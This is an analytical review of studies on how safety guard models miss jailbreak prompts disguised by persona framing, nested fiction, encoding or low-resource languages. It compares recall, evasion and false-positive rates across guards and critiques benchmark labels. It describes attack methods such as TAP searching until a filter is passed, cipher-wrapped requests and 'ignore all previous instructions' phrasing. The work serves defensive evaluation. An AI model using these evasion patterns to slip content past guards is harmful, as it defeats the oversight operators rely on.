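# How safety classifiers miss role-play, fictional and encoded jailbreak prompts

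## What guard models judge and what counts as a missed jailbreak

A guard model is a classifier that labels text passing through a chat system as safe or unsafe. It is separate from the chat model, which writes the answers. Developers also train the chat model to refuse harmful requests, but users have found many ways around that training. A prompt written to get around it is called a jailbreak prompt. The guard model is a second check, and some jailbreak prompts get past it too.

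A jailbreak prompt usually has two parts. The payload is the harmful request, and the disguise is whatever surrounds or transforms it so that it does not look like a direct harmful request. A direct request is the payload with no disguise.

### Where the guard sits

A developer can put a guard before the chat model, after it, or both. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, also describes detectors that read the chat model's internal activity while it runs. These usually work only with open models because they need access to the model's internals.

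According to NVIDIA's page for Llama Guard 4, one of Meta's guards, filtering prompts catches unsafe content before the chat model answers, while filtering replies gives the chat model a chance to answer first. The reply also gives the guard more evidence. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) points out that the same underlying guard can pass a prompt as safe and then correctly flag it once it also has the reply.

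*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested guards on both prompts and replies, using 417 harmful requests from public test sets. One attack hides the request in a programming exercise that includes the means to decode it. With GPT-4 Turbo as the chat model, Llama Guard flagged 39% of these prompts and 77% of the replies, and in 21% of attempts it flagged neither. Presumably the replies were easier to flag because the chat model had already decoded the request. With PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewording the request, Llama Guard flagged 62% of the prompts but only 31% of the replies. Some of that drop is not the guard's failure, because the percentages are out of all the harmful requests, including those the chat model refused, and a refusal contains nothing to flag. GPT-4, which served as the judge, rated only 56% of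 the PAIR replies harmful.

Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the guard allows it and the chat model's answer is harmful. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that end in a harmful answer, so it depends on both the guard and the chat model.

### From text to verdict

Llama Guard is itself a language model, fine-tuned for classification. According to Microsoft's *Llama-Guard-3-1B* page, it writes out whether the content is safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, lists the hazard categories that the content violates. Beneath the written word are two scores, one for each label. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, read the scores directly: the guard blocks when the "unsafe" score $u$ is higher than the "safe" score $s$. If only those two labels are possible, the probability of "unsafe" is

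$$p = \frac{e^{u}}{e^{u}+e^{s}},$$

which exceeds 0.5 exactly when $u > s$. So the written verdict has a threshold of 0.5 built in, and a developer who has the scores can choose a different one.

A guard's scores should be taken at the position where it gives its verdict. One of the two guards that Zhang and colleagues studied emits two line breaks before its verdict. When they took the scores at the first position, that guard appeared to block nothing, although it actually blocks almost everything.

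Smaller guards output a number instead of text. The documentation page *Prompt Guard 2* describes a classifier, also from Meta, that gives each prompt a probability of being malicious and then picks the more likely label. The choice of threshold can matter more than how well the guard ranks prompts overall. Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M* model card compares the first and second versions on English prompts by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Their AUCs are close, at .987 and .998. But when the threshold is set to flag only 1% of harmless prompts, the first version catches 21.2% of attacks and the second catches 97.5%. The first version could get both of its figures if just over 1% of harmless prompts scored above most of the attacks. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that the behaviour of detectors that read a chat model's internals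 may also depend on the data developers used to set the threshold.

### Harmful requests and attempts to override the rules

A guard model can judge whether a prompt asks for something harmful or whether it is an attempt to override the chat model's rules. People often confuse these tasks, but a prompt can meet either criterion without the other. For example, a plain request for help in hurting a neighbour is harmful but isn't an override attempt, while a prompt telling the model to forget its instructions and write a limerick is a harmless override attempt.

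*WildGuard* (2024) introduced a guard for the first task, together with a dataset of 92,000 labelled examples that include both direct requests and jailbreaks. The guard's instructions contain three questions, none of them about whether the request is disguised: whether the user's request is harmful, whether the reply is a refusal, and whether the reply is harmful. *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection* (2025) tested the guard on prompts alone, leaving the reply blank and counting a prompt as unsafe if the answer to the first question was yes.

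Prompt Guard 2 does the second task. Meta defines "malicious" as an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, whether or not the prompt is harmful or likely to work. By that definition the limerick prompt is malicious and the plain request about the neighbour is benign, so a test that scores Prompt Guard 2 against harm labels evaluates it on a task Meta did not design it for. Other definitions fall in between. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) defines a jailbreak input as an attempt to bypass safeguards in order to obtain harmful content, which would exclude the limerick.

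Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, built a small guard that judges whether a prompt is safe and detects jailbreak strategies in one pass. When they treated any detected strategy as grounds for an "unsafe" verdict, the guard's F1 score (a measure that combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct) rose from 95.8 to 98.5 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. On OpenAI's moderation set, which has more borderline prompts, it fell from 73.0 to 70.3 because of extra false positives. Their default rule leaves out the strategy signal. In the training data, a language model assigned strategy labels only to unsafe prompts, and every safe prompt automatically got the label "benign", so the guard never saw a harmless role-play prompt labelled as role-play.

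The second task is hard even for a strong general model. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), GPT-5 recognised 65.9% of jailbreak attempts from the user's side of the conversation, and 78.0% when its instructions included a taxonomy of techniques.

### Four families of disguise

A request for a pancake recipe can stand in for the payload:

- Persona framing asks the model to answer as a character who has no rules. (The user wants the recipe from a chef who obeys no cookbook.)
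- Nested fiction places the payload inside a story or scenario, sometimes several layers deep. (In a novel, a sailor finds a diary, and the diary contains the recipe.)
- Encoding changes the characters of the payload, from look-alike letters to ciphers. (The pancake question arrives in Morse code.)
- A low-resource language is one with little text available for training models. (The pancake question arrives in Zulu, which Wang and colleagues mention as a language where safety training is often weaker.)

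Researchers categorize jailbreaks differently. Zaratiana and colleagues have one category for fictional personas and scenarios together, and none for language. Xin and colleagues group nested scenarios and encryption under obfuscation. A rate for "role-play" in one paper may therefore cover much of what another paper puts in a different category. An attacker can also combine several types in one prompt.

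### Recall, false positive rate and evasion rate

Recall is the share of harmful prompts a guard flags, and the miss rate is one minus recall. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts the guard flags. To measure the evasion rate, take the payloads the guard flags when they are stated directly, then test disguised versions of the same payloads. The evasion rate is the share the guard no longer flags.

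In a hypothetical test, a guard model is given 100 payloads, each as a direct request and in a disguised version. It flags 95 of the direct requests and 60 of the disguised versions, including 57 payloads that it flags in both forms.

| | Disguised version flagged | Disguised version missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request flagged | 57 | 38 | 95 |
| Direct request missed | 3 | 2 | 5 |
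| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Recall falls 35 points, from 95% to 60%. The evasion rate is 40%, because 38 of the 95 payloads that the guard flagged in plain form got past it in disguise. The drop in recall is 35 points rather than 38 because the guard missed three other payloads in plain form but flagged them in disguise. The miss rate on the disguised prompts is also 40% (40 of 100), but the match with the evasion rate is a coincidence.

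The totals of 95 and 60 do not determine the evasion rate. The number of payloads lost could be anything from 35 to 40, which puts the rate between 37% and 42%. The drop in recall and the evasion rate can also differ by much more than this. Suppose a weaker guard flags 50 of the direct requests and 30 of the disguised ones, all 30 among the 50. Its recall drops only 20 points, but the disguise defeats it just as often, in 20 cases out of 50. The evasion rate separates the effect of the disguise from the difficulty of the payload, but it does not show how weak the guard was to begin with, so recall is still needed alongside it.

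Both figures should also be reported with a false positive rate. A guard that flags everything has perfect recall and an evasion rate of zero, and Xin and colleagues found one that flagged every harmless prompt in their set. The harmless prompts should have the same disguise as the harmful ones. If the invented guard flags 5 of 100 ordinary harmless prompts but 55 of 100 disguised harmless prompts, then it is mostly reacting to the disguise when it catches 60% of disguised payloads. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues ran every encoding on 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on matching topics.

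*GuardrailAgent* (2026) includes a set of harmless role-play prompts that a language model generated from a single example. In the example, a college admissions officer under threat of severe consequences wants to know how to identify applicants' race. Two careful annotators could disagree about whether that is harmless.

### Hard cases for the label "unsafe"

All these rates depend on correctly sorting the prompts into harmful and harmless. Disguised prompts can be missorted in a few recurring ways.

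A persona template with no payload might spend several paragraphs describing a character without rules and never make a request. It should be labeled "safe" on the harm task, because it asks for nothing harmful, and positive on the override task. Zaratiana and colleagues report a milder case, in which a prompt began by telling the model to ignore all previous instructions, then asked it to act as a marketing expert. The benchmark labeled the prompt "safe", but their guard flagged it. If 20 of the 100 "unsafe" prompts in a test set were empty templates, a guard that judged harm perfectly would score 80% recall. A developer may still want to block the template, since the payload could follow in the next message, but then the label should apply to the whole conversation.

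A genuine request for dark fiction should also be "safe" on both tasks. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) notes that aggressively tuned jailbreak detectors flag harmless prompts whose wording resembles that of unsafe ones, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. In the tests by Xin and colleagues, a request for a poem about the Holocaust was a false positive; its harmful counterpart asked for a poem praising the Nazi party. An ordinary murder scene differs from a nested-fiction jailbreak in whether the text would still help someone do harm outside the story. A scene in which a poisoner is nervous at dinner would not, but one in which she recites a correct procedure would, and it should be labeled "unsafe" however good the prose is.

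The third case is a disguise that changes the request so much that nothing harmful remains. An automatic rewriter might turn a request for instructions into a request for a story in which a character vaguely mentions having followed some. A test set that copies the "unsafe" label from the original payload will then count the guard's correct "safe" verdict as a miss. *DoubtProbe* (2026) counts a reply as harmful only if it materially assists the harmful request. The same rule works for prompts, so the benchmark should label each disguised prompt by what it now asks for. If 10 of the 38 lost payloads in the invented example had become harmless in this way, they should be removed from both the numerator and the denominator, making the evasion rate 28/85, or 33%.

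Harmless replies from one chat model don't show whether a fictional framing has removed the harmful request, so checking for this takes more than one model. Xin and colleagues tested DeepInception, a nested-fiction attack, on several. Their judge rated 62% of Vicuna-7B's replies harmful but none of Qwen2.5-7B's. So most of the harmful requests had survived the fiction, and Qwen2.5-7B had refused them or answered harmlessly for some other reason.

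The most awkward prompts to label are encoded ones that the chat model cannot read either. Of the 19 encoding conditions that Zhang and colleagues applied, Llama-3.1-8B could not decode 12 at all, and Mistral-7B could not decode 14. Such a prompt is unsafe by a standard of intent, because its writer meant harm, and an operator looking for abusive users might well want it flagged. But when the guard protects a chat model that can do nothing with the text, letting the prompt through does no harm, and counting it as a missed jailbreak inflates the miss rate. It is fairer to label the prompt "unsafe" when the chat model behind the guard can decode it, and to leave it out of the count when the model cannot. Whoever maintains the benchmark then has to repeat the decoding check for each new chat model.

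## Tests on jailbreak prompts that people wrote

The obvious way to test guards is to run them on jailbreak prompts that people have posted online or written for the purpose, and count how many they flag. This gives recall but not an evasion rate, because the collected prompts come without plain versions to compare them with.

### Ten guards on 1,445 prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten openly available guards on 1,445 English prompts, 935 labeled "refuse" and 510 labeled "allow". Of the harmful prompts, 700 come from two public collections of jailbreaks, the larger of which contains prompts that users shared in 2022 and 2023. Another 100 are plain harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Young wrote the other 135, along with ten of the harmless prompts. More than half of those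 135 use a professional pretext instead of a persona, with the user claiming to be testing a company's security or doing academic research. The harmless prompts are mostly ordinary conversations.

Each guard received each prompt once, and a set of rules turned its output into "refuse" or "allow".

| Guard | Developer | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Alibaba | 82.0% | 91.2% |
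| WildGuard-7B | Allen AI | 78.0% | 91.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | IBM | 77.1% | 88.0% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | Meta | 57.6% | 64.1% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | IBM | 49.9% | 65.7% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | Google | 44.9% | 94.3% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | NVIDIA | 44.8% | 89.8% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | Google | 32.2% | 95.9% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | Meta | 21.8% | 97.3% |
| LlamaGuard-7B | community fine-tune | 4.5% | 99.4% |

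Larger guards did not always do better than smaller ones from the same family. The 2B ShieldGemma beat the 9B version, and the 1B Llama Guard 3 beat the 8B version, although the 1B model failed to pass 36% of the harmless prompts. But IBM's 8B guard did much better than its 5B guard on both harmful and harmless prompts, though the two also have different version numbers.

Young also averaged the guards' misses by type of prompt:

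| Type of prompt | Number | Passed as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Collected jailbreaks, first collection | 401 | 45.9% |
| Collected jailbreaks, second collection | 299 | 45.0% |
| JailbreakBench requests | 100 | 7.8% to 24.4%, depending on topic |
| New, research pretext | 47 | 73.8% |
| New, multi-step scenario | 10 | 81.1% |
| New, social engineering | 10 | 82.2% |
| New, business pretext | 28 | 87.3% |
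| New, borderline question | 10 | 87.8% |

(The averages seem to leave out one guard. With ten prompts per category, a figure like 87.8% is possible for nine guards but not for ten.)

At least seven of the ten guards failed on each of 291 prompts. Young describes these as mostly persona prompts, such as those telling a model it can now do anything, and requests that claim a research purpose, but gives no count for either type. Young wrote only 145 prompts, so at least half of the 291 must come from public sources, where the guards' developers could have found them.

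### Which of Young's results hold up

Some of the harmful prompts counted as misses received no verdict. Young reports that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B flagged 49.9% of the harmful prompts and allowed only 12.5%. For the remaining 38% or so, the rules apparently found no verdict in its output. This is partly because this guard and Nemotron sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it, in 11.1% and 13.6% of their responses respectively. In one case, Nemotron took on the persona that the prompt described. The effect of these failures depends on the system around the guard. If the developer blocks every prompt that comes back without a verdict, this Granite guard's recall could be as high as 87.5%, but the system would also block more harmless prompts.

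A guard's accuracy can also depend on its instructions. Young tested five of the guards with seven sets of instructions, and ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard and Granite-Guardian-3.3 varied by no more than 1.2 points. The high scores at the top of the table therefore look reliable, but some of the low ones partly reflect the instructions used.

A bigger problem is that the answer key marks every collected jailbreak "refuse", including any persona template with no payload. One of Young's examples of a guard failing is a persona description that makes no request, which a guard that judges only harm should call safe. Young doesn't say how many of the 700 collected prompts lack a payload. *AprielGuard* (2025), which introduces a guard from ServiceNow, avoids the problem by giving each prompt two independent labels, one for harm and one for adversarial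 behaviour. Its comparison of earlier guards lists WildGuard and Granite Guardian as detecting jailbreaks, but not Llama Guard or ShieldGemma. Young's ranking roughly follows that division, so part of the gap between WildGuard and Llama Guard may come from what their developers built them to detect.

The labels on the new prompts are even more doubtful. The "refuse" categories include a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed, and a plea for a late refund after a death in the family. Young reports that annotators agreed closely on these labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but this doesn't show that any guard was built to apply the same standard. Most of the miss rates above 80% come from groups of ten prompts like these, so they are weak evidence about whether guards miss dangerous requests.

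The business category has 28 prompts and the highest overall error rate, 96.8%, which is about eight correct verdicts out of 252 across nine guards. LlamaGuard-3-1B gave seven of the eight, flagging 25% of the business prompts. It also failed to pass 36% of the harmless prompts, so there is no reason to think it recognised anything harmful in the business prompts.

There is also a mistake in the description of the data. The five sources in Young's table add up to 1,545 prompts, not 1,445. The whole discrepancy is on the harmless side, where the entries sum to 610 against a stated total of 510. The most likely explanation is that the 100 harmless JailbreakBench prompts dropped out, because the error table lists 100 JailbreakBench prompts and 510 benign ones. The harmful entries do sum to 935, so the recall figures are unaffected. (The same two tables also divide the 700 collected jailbreaks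 differently, 500 and 200 in one and 401 and 299 in the other.)

Young's main finding is that Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on published prompts to 33.8% on new ones. Accuracy, unlike recall, depends on the share of harmless prompts, which differs greatly between the two sets. About 500 of the 1,300 published prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that passed every prompt would score 38% on the published set and 7% on the new one, a drop of 31 points, though it would be no worse at catching new jailbreaks than published ones.

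Young's totals are enough to work out approximate recalls. Qwen3Guard flagged 82.0% of 935 harmful prompts, or 767. It got 49 of the 145 new prompts right, and between 0 and 10 of those were harmless. It must therefore have flagged 39 to 49 of the 135 new harmful prompts and 718 to 728 of the 800 published ones. The same calculation for four other guards gives quite a different picture from the reported accuracies:

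| Guard | Accuracy, published to new | Recall on published prompts | Recall on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% to 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% to 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% to 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% to 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% to 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

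The falls for Qwen3Guard and Granite-Guardian-3.3 remain, but LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point fall disappears, since it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both the published set and the new one. Young praises Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B for generalising best, but it flagged only about half of the harmful prompts in each set.

The same arithmetic shows that individual guards vary widely around the 45.9% average. Even if Qwen3Guard caught all 100 JailbreakBench requests, it flagged at least 618 of the 700 collected jailbreaks, so it missed at most 12% of them. LlamaGuard-3-8B missed at least 74%. Empty templates could account for some of the misses, but the guards still performed differently on the same prompts, at least if a developer wants these prompts refused.

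### Recall by collection

Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, compared 15 defences, including guards, commercial moderation services and small classifiers they trained themselves. They found that each defence's recall varied a lot across jailbreak datasets, depending on the style of jailbreak. They also pooled the datasets into two groups. The first, with 1,844 malicious prompts, supplied the training data for their own classifiers, which they tested on held-out prompts. The second, with 376 malicious prompts, came from datasets those classifiers had not trained on, including a few collections of persona jailbreaks.

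| Defence | Recall, first group | Recall, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 91.6% | 94.4% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 73.3% | 49.7% |
| DeBERTa classifier, trained by Zizzo and colleagues | 96.3% | 91.0% |
| Random forest on single words, trained by Zizzo and colleagues | 61.8% | 39.6% |

Llama Guard 2 and Granite Guardian were not trained on the first group for this study, so the split between familiar and unfamiliar datasets doesn't apply to them. For these two models, the groups are just different mixtures of prompts. Llama Guard 2 lost 24 points on the second group, but Granite Guardian did not have this problem. Granite Guardian's recall came with many false alarms, though. The second group had about 27 harmless prompts for every malicious one, so flagging roughly 5% of the harmless ones made 60% of its flags false alarms.

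The second group mixes persona jailbreaks with other prompts, so it can't show clearly whether persona framing caused Llama Guard 2's drop. Two of its collections consist largely of persona and similar jailbreaks. Together they held 97 prompts, about a quarter of the group, before Zizzo and colleagues removed duplicates. Their overview also tags a third dataset of 100 prompts as role-playing, but according to their appendix, these are direct malicious instructions that ChatGPT wrote while playing a persona. A fourth dataset with the same tag, in the first group, comes from a game in which players try to get a model to reveal a password. Its prompts use role-play but have no harmful payload in the usual sense.

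Two rows of the results can't be right. The Azure service has identical scores in both groups, and OpenAI's moderation service has a recall of 84.5% on the combined data but only 17.1% and 7.4% on the two parts. The combined figures for Llama Guard 2 and Granite Guardian are consistent with their scores on the two parts.

Wang and colleagues also used a random sample of 1,000 real jailbreaks from a public collection, but measured attack success rates rather than the guards' recall.

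### Did the guards train on the test?

Young suspects that Qwen3Guard and other classifiers did well on published prompts because those prompts were in their training data, a problem usually called contamination. This is plausible, since public jailbreaks are an obvious source of training data. Zizzo and colleagues trained their classifiers partly on the same collection of 2022–2023 jailbreaks from which Young took 500 test prompts. But Young acknowledges that contamination can't be proven. The new prompts might also be harder, or just different.

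*GuardNet* (2026) offers what looks like a clear case. A public detector from the company ProtectAI scored a perfect F1 of 1.000 on a test set that overlaps with public data, and 0.000 on 200 JailbreakBench prompts that were new to it. The paper interprets this as memorisation. There is a less dramatic explanation, however. ProtectAI's detector looks for prompt injection, which means attempts to override a model's instructions, and the harmful JailbreakBench prompts are plain requests that override nothing. A detector that did its own job perfectly would flag none of them and also score zero. (Young, meanwhile, counts JailbreakBench among the published prompts that guards may have memorised. Whether a test set is "unseen" depends on the guard.)

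Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, shows that scores can fall on new datasets without any contamination. Fomin trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of four language models, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. The pooled AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 points higher in ordinary cross-validation, which holds back some prompts from each dataset, than in a stricter test that holds back a whole dataset. Neither test scores a classifier on its own training prompts, so memorising answers can't explain the difference. It presumably comes from the classifiers learning what each dataset looks like, including keyword shortcuts.

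These are small classifiers rather than finished guards, and a similar drop in Qwen3Guard could still have both causes. Not all guards do badly on data they weren't trained on. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a recall of 96.15% on WildJailbreak, a dataset designed for jailbreak analysis, for a guard trained on WildGuard's data. That training data already contained jailbreaks, though, so the result is good evidence of how the guard handles a new test set but weaker evidence of how it handles a new kind of disguise.

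### Misses without any disguise

Safety classifiers can miss many unsafe samples even when nothing disguises them. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 open guards on 79,331 samples, 43,393 of them unsafe. The guard with the highest recall, a 4B version of Qwen Guard, caught 83.97% of the unsafe samples. Llama Guard 4 missed 67% of them, and GPT-OSS Safeguard, a 20B model from OpenAI, missed 75%. A classifier built only for hate speech missed even more.

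This is a much larger test than Young's, but it contains almost no jailbreaks. RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text, supplies 67,521 of the samples, which the benchmark labels unsafe when an automatic toxicity score exceeds 0.5. Only 257 samples come from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two lists of forbidden requests. Llama Guard 4 flagged 92% of the HarmBench requests but only 22% of the unsafe RealToxicityPrompts samples, although neither set disguises its content. The guard's hazard categories and a general toxicity score evidently measure different things.

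Qwen Guard ranks first by recall only because Harsh and colleagues counted its third verdict, "controversial", as unsafe. Counting that verdict as safe would have lowered its recall to 46.75% and put it in tenth place. The ranking by recall also doesn't show that, with "controversial" counted as unsafe, Qwen Guard flagged about 46% of the safe samples. Those samples all come from RealToxicityPrompts, so some may be mildly toxic text that fell just below the toxicity cutoff. Raising that cutoff from 0.5 to 0.7 increases Qwen Guard's recall to 92.3% without any change to the guard.

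### Misses that the developers read by hand

Few papers look at individual misses. Zaratiana and colleagues inspected a subset of GLiGuard's errors on five benchmarks and found that several of the harmful prompts it had missed were elaborate fictional narratives or role-play. One cast the model as a novelist working on a cyberpunk thriller about a software vulnerability. The researchers suggest that a long, sophisticated story dilutes the signal of harm, and they list role-play among the weaknesses to fix.

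This fits Young's 291 difficult prompts, but it's an impression from reading errors. Zaratiana and colleagues don't say how many misses they read or what share were fiction, and only two of the six misses they print are stories. The others include a question about pirating songs and a request for an advertisement persuading children to eat detergent. The researchers also don't report how many fictional prompts GLiGuard caught. If the benchmarks contain many such prompts, several misses might not be unusual.

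Many of the other prompts counted as misses were probably classified correctly. They included a question about wiping out the competition, a request for Frodo Baggins's driving licence number, and the remark "Yes, that is the one," all of which the benchmarks had labelled unsafe. Some were fragments of longer conversations that the original annotators had judged as a whole. In all the missed prompts that Zaratiana and colleagues examined from OpenAI's moderation set, people were describing their own injuries or past self-harm. Problems like these inflate miss rates even on benchmarks unrelated to jailbreaks.

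Even if the labels were perfect, a miss by GLiGuard on the cyberpunk prompt would not show that the fictional frame caused it. The cause might have been the story's length, or that the request was vaguer than a direct one. The guard might also have let through the same question about a vulnerability without the story. Young's averages have the same problem. Guards let through 8% to 24% of the JailbreakBench requests and about 46% of the collected jailbreaks, but the collected jailbreaks also contain different requests, and some may contain none. To measure how many of those misses the disguise caused, someone would have to extract each underlying request, state it plainly and run the guards on it.

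## Controlled comparisons of disguised and plain requests

Three studies come close to testing guards on the same requests with and without a disguise. Xin and colleagues ran 417 harmful requests through a range of published attacks and six filters. Wang and colleagues tested guards against nine attacks and recorded the chat model's answers as well as the guards' verdicts. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used current general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, as guards.

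The three studies differ in how well they control the request. Most of Li and colleagues' disguises leave the request unchanged word for word, while some of Xin and colleagues' attacks reword it. Wang and colleagues used the same 100 requests for six of their nine attacks but did not report how many of those requests the guards flag in plain form.

### Six filters on the same requests

Xin and colleagues took their requests from five public test sets, removed near-duplicates, and paired each one with a harmless prompt on the same topic. Among their filters, Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service check for harmful content. So does o3, a general reasoning model from OpenAI, which they asked whether the text describes harmful behaviour. PromptGuard (the first version of Meta's classifier) and InjecGuard check for attempts to override instructions. GradSafe works from the gradients inside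 a Llama-2 model, so it is not strictly a separate guard.

Three of the attacks disguise the request in different ways. DeepInception builds a fiction with several layers, ReNeLLM rewrites the request and then nests it in a scenario, and CodeChameleon encrypts the request inside a programming exercise. The table gives the percentage of prompts each filter flagged before they reached the chat model, which was Llama-2-7B for these three attacks.

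| Filter | Harmless prompts flagged | Direct requests | Layered fiction | Rewriting and scenario nesting | Function-based cipher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 6% | 96% | 87% | 81% | 54% |
| OpenAI moderation | 5% | 77% | 73% | 34% | 3% |
| o3 | 14% | 99% | 92% | 92% | 98% |
| GradSafe | 12% | 97% | 15% | 15% | 0% |
| InjecGuard | 6% | 47% | 54% | 66% | 0% (100% with the six other chat models) |
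| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% (100% with the six other chat models) |

The paper reports only totals, so each evasion rate can only be given as a range. If every column covers the same requests, then of those Llama Guard flagged in plain form, it missed 9% to 14% when they were disguised with layered fiction, 16% to 20% when they were rewritten with scenario nesting, and 44% to 48% when they were put into the cipher. The corresponding figures for the moderation service are 5% to 35%, 56% to 86%, and at least 96%.

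Layered fiction alone had fairly little effect on either of the filters that judge harm, presumably because the request stays readable inside the story, while the cipher leaves few harmful words on the surface. Determining whether a guard decodes such text internally would require measurements inside the guard. The result for fiction also varied little across the seven target chat models. Llama Guard flagged 87% to 90% of the DeepInception prompts, compared with 35% to 56% of the cipher prompts.

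InjecGuard shows the opposite pattern and flags more disguised requests than plain ones, as one would expect of a detector of override attempts. Its perfect score on the cipher with six chat models is therefore probably due more to the programming exercise than to the request inside it. The same could be true of o3, the only harm-judging filter that held up on all three attacks. It may have decrypted the requests, or it may flag any encrypted request. Nobody can tell from these data, because Xin and colleagues tested their harmless prompts only in plain form.

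### Errors and gaps in the figures

The direct-request column is the weakest part of the comparison. Xin and colleagues don't say how many prompts they used for it, and it may be fewer than the full 417 pairs. One figure appears to show 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, but these numbers are probably percentages of a larger sample, because a recall of 77% or 47% is impossible with 50 prompts. The figure also conflicts with the paper's table on some false positive rates. For GradSafe, the figure implies about 2%, while the table gives 12%. This section uses the table's rates, which are at least consistent with the precision scores beside them.

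Some rows of the main results can't be right either. With GPT-4 Turbo as the chat model, Llama Guard reportedly flagged 92% of the ReNeLLM prompts and 90% of the replies, yet 21% of attempts got past both checks. At most 8% could have, since only 8% of the prompts went unflagged. InjecGuard's zero on the cipher in the table above is probably a misprint for 100%, because the paper also reports that no attempt got past it.

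With Mistral-7B, several ReNeLLM figures seem to be in the wrong columns. The main table shows GradSafe flagging 75% of the prompts and o3 flagging 71%, while a chart of the same experiment shows 3% for GradSafe and 97% for o3. Errors like these make small differences between cells unreliable. The moderation service's sharp drop in detection on the cipher is a much more reliable finding, because it flagged between 1% and 10% of those prompts with every chat model.

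It is also unclear which version of Llama Guard this was, because the paper describes the original, which Meta built on Llama 2, but links to the third.

### What "caught by some filter" is worth

Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack they tried, and that earlier work may therefore have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice. The second conclusion is reasonable, because most published success rates come from chat models with no filter, and adding one blocks many attacks not designed to get past it.

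The first half is less impressive than it sounds, because one of the six filters is PromptGuard, which flagged every harmless prompt. Xin and colleagues acknowledge the over-flagging but still cite PromptGuard alongside o3 as evidence that even stealthy attacks fail. They added its "jailbreak" and "injection" scores and set the threshold at 0.99, so a lenient cutoff doesn't explain the false positives. Adding the two scores may be the cause, since a user's ordinary instructions could resemble an injection.

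Wang and colleagues tested the same 86M-parameter model and got almost the opposite result. It had one of the lower false positive rates among the guards they tested, but it missed 94% of the prompts from two attacks. Much of the difference probably comes from how each group converted the model's scores into classifications.

Without PromptGuard, the claim rests mostly on o3. Relying on it has costs:

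- It flagged 14% of the harmless prompts, more than any other filter except PromptGuard. These prompts share topics with harmful ones (the history of bomb technology, for example), so the rate on everyday traffic should be lower.
- It took 7.22 seconds per conversation to check both the prompt and the reply, compared with 0.028 seconds for Llama Guard. (The paper's table has these figures in seconds and its text in milliseconds. Seconds are far more plausible for a reasoning model.)
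- It cost $0.0096 per conversation, or $9,600 for a million.

A developer could instead run several filters and block whatever any of them flags. But the five filters other than PromptGuard would together block between 14% and 43% of the harmless prompts, depending on how much their false positives overlap.

The attackers in the main experiment did not know that a filter was there. In a smaller test, Xin and colleagues used TAP, an attack in which one language model proposes many rewordings and another discards the weak ones. The chat model was Mistral-7B, and the moderation service checked its replies. Ordinary TAP succeeded in 28.4% of attempts. When they changed TAP to keep searching until a reply also passed the filter, it succeeded in 88.3%, compared with 97.6% with no filter. The average number of rounds rose from 2.0 to 3.4.

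They interpret this as evidence that filters make attacks take more effort. That is true, but an extra round or two is little extra work for a program. They did not run this test against o3, where it would have been most informative.

### Passing the guard and getting a harmful answer

Wang and colleagues report each guard's miss rate alongside the attack success rate, so their results show how often a missed prompt led to a harmful answer. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

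The table shows six of their nine attacks on Llama-3-8B, with either Llama Guard or WildGuard checking the prompt.

| Attack | Harmful answers, no guard | Llama Guard: missed | Llama Guard: harmful answers | WildGuard: missed | WildGuard: harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected jailbreaks | 7.8% | 56.3% | 6.2% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| TAP | 13.0% | 46.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| LLM-Fuzzer (varies human-written templates) | 49.0% | 68.0% | 45.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
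| DrAttack (splits the request into parts) | 10.0% | 84.0% | 10.0% | 50.0% | 8.0% |
| Translation into Bengali | 4.4% | 95.2% | 4.4% | 79.7% | 4.4% |
| X-Teaming (several turns of conversation) | 91.0% | 100.0% | 91.0% | 98.0% | 96.0% |

TAP, LLM-Fuzzer and X-Teaming write new prompts for each guard, so an attack can do slightly better with a guard than without one.

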